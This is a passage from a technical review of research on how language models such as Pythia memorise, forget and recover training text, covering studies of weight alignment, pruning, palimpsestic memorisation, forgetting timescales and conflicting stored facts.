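Memory of the passages probably doesn't explain the earliest part of this lead. By step 1,000, the model had trained on about a million sequences, or roughly 1% of the data set, so a passage with five copies had at most about a 5% chance of having appeared even once. By step 256, a passage would have needed nearly 400 copies in the data set to have appeared once on average. Some recited sequences may have had that many, but the recollected ones by definition did not. Their early lead must come mainly from being easier to predict, or from resembling other text the model had already trained on.

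The alignment measures give some early warning of memorisation beyond what loss provides. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only loss correctly labelled 84.4% of the 128 sequences as memorised or unmemorised. Adding the measures raised this to 90.6%, a difference of eight sequences. In Pythia-6.9B, where loss alone was less accurate, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

### Pushed back by other text

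Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups. The clearest differences were in alignment.

| Group | Alignment with the sequence's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Close to zero |
| Controls | About 0.18 | Close to zero |

(A sequence's own update doesn't reach an alignment of 1 because the optimiser rescales the change to each weight according to its recent history.)

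Training on a recited passage therefore lowers the passage's loss unusually directly, while training on other text tends to raise it again. Weight decay also worked against recited passages. Most of the damage was in the lowest four layers, where the loss on memorised sequences was also most sensitive to change. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many copies because each new copy repairs what training on other text has undone. In their account, recollected passages need only a few copies because they lie in directions that other updates barely affect.

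This is good evidence that other text competes with recited passages, but it may not explain why those passages need so many copies. If each copy of a passage lowers its loss by 0.3 nats and a copy arrives every 1,000 steps, the loss can stay level only if the steps in between raise it by 0.3 nats in total. The loss must rise between copies for any passage that keeps appearing in training after its loss has stopped falling. When a passage has few copies, its loss has fallen less, so other text has less to undo.

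An alignment near zero also doesn't show that rare passages are stored in a protected part of the network. The control groups were near zero too, and two unrelated directions in a space of a billion weights are almost always nearly at right angles. A fairer comparison would use unmemorised sequences with as many copies as the recited ones, because the duplicated controls only had to have six copies.

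The measurements have other limits. Each group has only 32 sequences, so a few unusual passages could shift an average. The simulated updates leave out momentum and estimate part of the optimiser's history from 256 other sequences. At each checkpoint, "other text" is a single batch taken from the end of training.

Other text can also help a model to memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* reports fine-tuning experiments in which memorised sequences can overlap with other text far more than unmemorised ones. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median count of shared eight-token phrases was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for unmemorised ones that Pythia-1.4B had learned in a similar way. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes email addresses that a model stopped reproducing, then reproduced again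 after training on text that partly overlapped with them. Whether a batch damages or restores a passage seems to depend partly on how much wording they share.

In the lower layers, the negative effect of other text and weight decay on memorised text weakened as Pythia models grew, and in the largest models the average effect of weight decay was slightly positive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* that forgetting increases with model size, but they count a sequence as forgotten when a smaller model memorised it and a larger one did not. The two findings don't conflict, because no model in that comparison lost a sequence it had memorised.

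### Setting the most influential weights to zero

To test whether their measurements identified weights that matter, Eichin and colleagues added up how much each weight had helped lower the loss on the 64 memorised sequences, then set the highest-ranking weights in the finished model to zero. Using scores from only the first 2,000 steps, they stopped nearly all extraction in Pythia-1B by removing one weight in 5,000. Using scores from later in training, they needed to remove only one in 50,000, and the loss on control text rose by less than 0.1 nats. They excluded the weights that turn tokens into vectors, because removing those stopped extraction but also broke the model.

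Most of the selected weights were in attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, the researchers could stop most recitation by switching off one attention head. Switching off the first head of the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, but raised the loss on control text by about 0.25 nats. Using the same search, they found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

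These results show that recitation depends on a small set of weights, many of which took on that role early in training. They are weaker evidence that the passages are stored in those weights, because the researchers chose the weights using the same sequences they tested. Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, and 10–20% of the sequences from the public lists failed when re-tested, before any intervention.

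### Earlier text beneath later text

If learning other text displaces memorised passages, a model should gradually forget a passage once its copies stop appearing. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues found in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) that standard image, speech and language models do forget specific examples over time, which makes privacy attacks on those examples less effective. They also proved that, in the worst case, some models can memorise an example forever. In *Hubble*, models began to forget even Wikipedia passages with 256 copies after the last insertion.

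In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they call palimpsestic memorisation, in which every training example influences the finished model but later examples weaken the influence of earlier ones. They compare the model to a palimpsest, a parchment that scribes scraped clean and reused, on which the older writing remains faintly visible.

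Potts, a co-author, illustrates this with text the model trained on at steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At step 80,000, the model had the lowest loss on the text from step 75,000, followed by the texts from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on the text from step 100,000, which it had not yet trained on. By the end of training, the more recently the model had trained on one of the five texts, the lower its loss on that text. A model that had trained on the same kind of data in a different order showed no such pattern.

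Kuditipudi and colleagues identify derived models by the correlation between training order and probability, which was typically between 0.001 and 0.1 across up to a million 64-token sequences. With a million sequences, chance alone usually produces a correlation of about 0.001, so even 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence of a link. They could use about a tenth as many sequences if they first subtracted an unrelated model's log-probabilities, which removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are.

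The researchers could still detect the order of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's first pass through the data after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. In small models that made up to ten passes through a collection of children's stories, reshuffled each time, they could detect the order of many of the earlier passes. The method also exposed an apparent labelling error, since the model published as the deduplicated version of Pythia-2.8B matches the training order of the ordinary version.

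This evidence concerns training text in general, most of which the models would never recite. It also can't show whether later text takes over the weights that an earlier text used, as the parchment image suggests, or whether drift in the weights erodes every trace at about the same rate. Either process would put the losses in the same order. Potts describes earlier work on Pythia-6.9B by Lesci and colleagues in which the effect of one batch fell soon after its peak to between a quarter and a third of its peak size, then levelled off. Part of a trace evidently fades quickly, while the rest is much harder to remove.

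### Lost from the output, kept in the hidden states

A model's output and hidden states can change at very different speeds during fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. One version of the grammar had six ways to expand each symbol into a pair of lower-level symbols. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

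The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from about half to nearly zero. But their hidden states still represented a deleted expansion and a permitted one as equivalent if both stood for the same symbol. When a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still use it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after fine-tuning that lasted orders of magnitude longer.

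Luo and colleagues trace the two changes to different causes. Training on the new data directly suppresses the deleted expansions, so the time this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The slow loss comes from random noise accumulating in the weights, and its time is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

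*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a similar division for facts. Fine-tuning on new facts first made the old ones harder to retrieve as a group, while each fact eroded separately and more slowly. In some settings, the model recovered old facts later in the same fine-tuning, without seeing them again. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing old data into the new training greatly reduces forgetting, but some remains because a model's capacity is limited.

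Hidden states can also reveal the order in which a model learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, with random names in place of real people. A probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time, including names the probe had not been trained on. After the model had trained for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain this.

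None of these experiments used memorised passages, but they make it more plausible that Pythia-1B still held the passages it stopped reciting and later recited again. Training on other text may have suppressed the output without removing what the model needed to produce it.

### Right answers beneath wrong ones

Competition at recall is easiest to study when a memorised answer contradicts a rule. For *Reason to Rote*, researchers trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, but made 5% of the answers wrong, such as 6108 instead of 7564 for 3536 + 4028. The model first learned to add, and by step 4,000 it gave the right answer even to the sums that had wrong answers in training. After about step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end it reproduced them almost perfectly and still got new sums right.

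The researchers then applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer in the memorised sums. At layer 2, the top prediction was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the figures were close to 0% and 100%, so the model had often computed the correct digit and then replaced it with the memorised one.

Memorised answers also depended on the computation they replaced. In a second task, a model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires it to identify the mentor first. Some of the answers in training were wrong, so knowing the mentor could not logically help the model recall them. Yet when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the hidden states, the model became worse at producing both the memorised wrong answers and the right ones, though the effect on the wrong answers was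 smaller.

The addition model memorised wrong answers through small adjustments to neurons it already used for adding. For the sum above, the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums changed little. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a checkpoint that had not yet memorised the wrong answers, the model recalled far fewer of those answers and still added correctly.

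Here a rule competes with an exception, but the exceptions are single answers, which the researchers call noisy labels, rather than passages. A licence rarely contradicts what a model has learned about English. The closest parallel would be an unusual word in the memorised text where ordinary usage strongly favours another. A model might first predict the ordinary word and replace it in later layers, but these experiments did not test that.

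### Two universities for one person

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictions between stored facts. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For 1,000 of them, a second biography changed one detail, such as the university or the employer. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 XL on all the biographies and another on a version without the contradictions. They then prompted both with texts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

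Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure prediction entropy at each of the later layers. Entropy fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48. After that, it continued towards zero in the model without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other, as more than one answer gained probability. Three other models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, showed the same divergence in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the conflict arises and is settled in the last few layers.

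They also tried to make the model switch answers. For each person, they found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given, and amplified their output fivefold. GPT-2 XL switched in 96% of cases, compared with 78% for contradictions about real people and events. Some heads supported only one of the two answers, and these were more common for the fictional people. The researchers suggest that a model retrieves the competing facts through separate sets of heads and gives the answer with the stronger signal.

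The logit lens may make the conflict seem to start in a later layer than it does, because two facts could compete in earlier layers without affecting the measured entropy. The choice of heads has the same bias towards late layers.

Pham and colleagues found little sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts, but the evidence is mixed. When they replaced activations only in the heads that were important for at least half of the people, GPT-2 XL switched in under 5% of the fictional cases and Qwen3-4B in 51.5%.

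Related facts may also compete more than unrelated ones. In *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), models lost more of what they had learned about official languages after training on facts about people's native and working languages than after facts about occupations and record labels.

When a model loses general skills during training, the change may begin much closer to the input. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, presented at ICML in 2026, Li and Sreedhar tracked a model with 11.5 million parameters as it trained on simple stories. Most word associations remained stable once the model had learned them, but three of eight structural skills peaked within about the first 2,000 steps and then declined in every run. Accuracy at ending sentences, for example, fell from 74% to 24%.

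Li and Sreedhar traced that decline to the first three layers by swapping hidden states between checkpoints. Restoring the earlier states in those layers raised accuracy by 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in another, although the second result was statistically weak. The most important head differed between the runs. They hypothesise that the result reflects a gap between memorisation and generalisation that opens during training. The tests did not involve memorised passages or stored facts, and the decline alone does not show that memorised associations caused it.

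### Has anyone watched two passages compete?

No published study appears to have followed two memorised passages as they compete in a model's hidden states. Pham and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this. A researcher would plant two passages with the same opening but different continuations in the training data, vary the number of copies of each, and track each passage's next word through the layers. Models trained on only one of the passages would show how its next word develops without competition.

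The closest existing work on recall is Lasy and colleagues' circuit study of GPT-Neo, but in that study a passage competed with general usage, not with another passage.

Experiments that do test whether texts compete with each other measure only the models' output. Speicher and colleagues trained models on a series of random strings. The models forgot earlier strings as they memorised new ones, but this forgetting slowed as the series went on, whether or not the models had been trained beforehand. This may be because the models needed fewer updates to memorise each new string, which left less time for damage to the old ones.

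Within the weights, learning to recite one passage seems to make others slightly easier to recite. Eichin and colleagues also measured how training on one of their test sequences affected the others, and found that recited sequences were positively aligned throughout training. Until about step 20,000, most of this alignment came from attention heads in the lower layers. This may be because the passages share a mechanism for looking back at the prompt. However, similar wording or style could produce the same alignment, and an average over 32 sequences could hide pairs that interfere.
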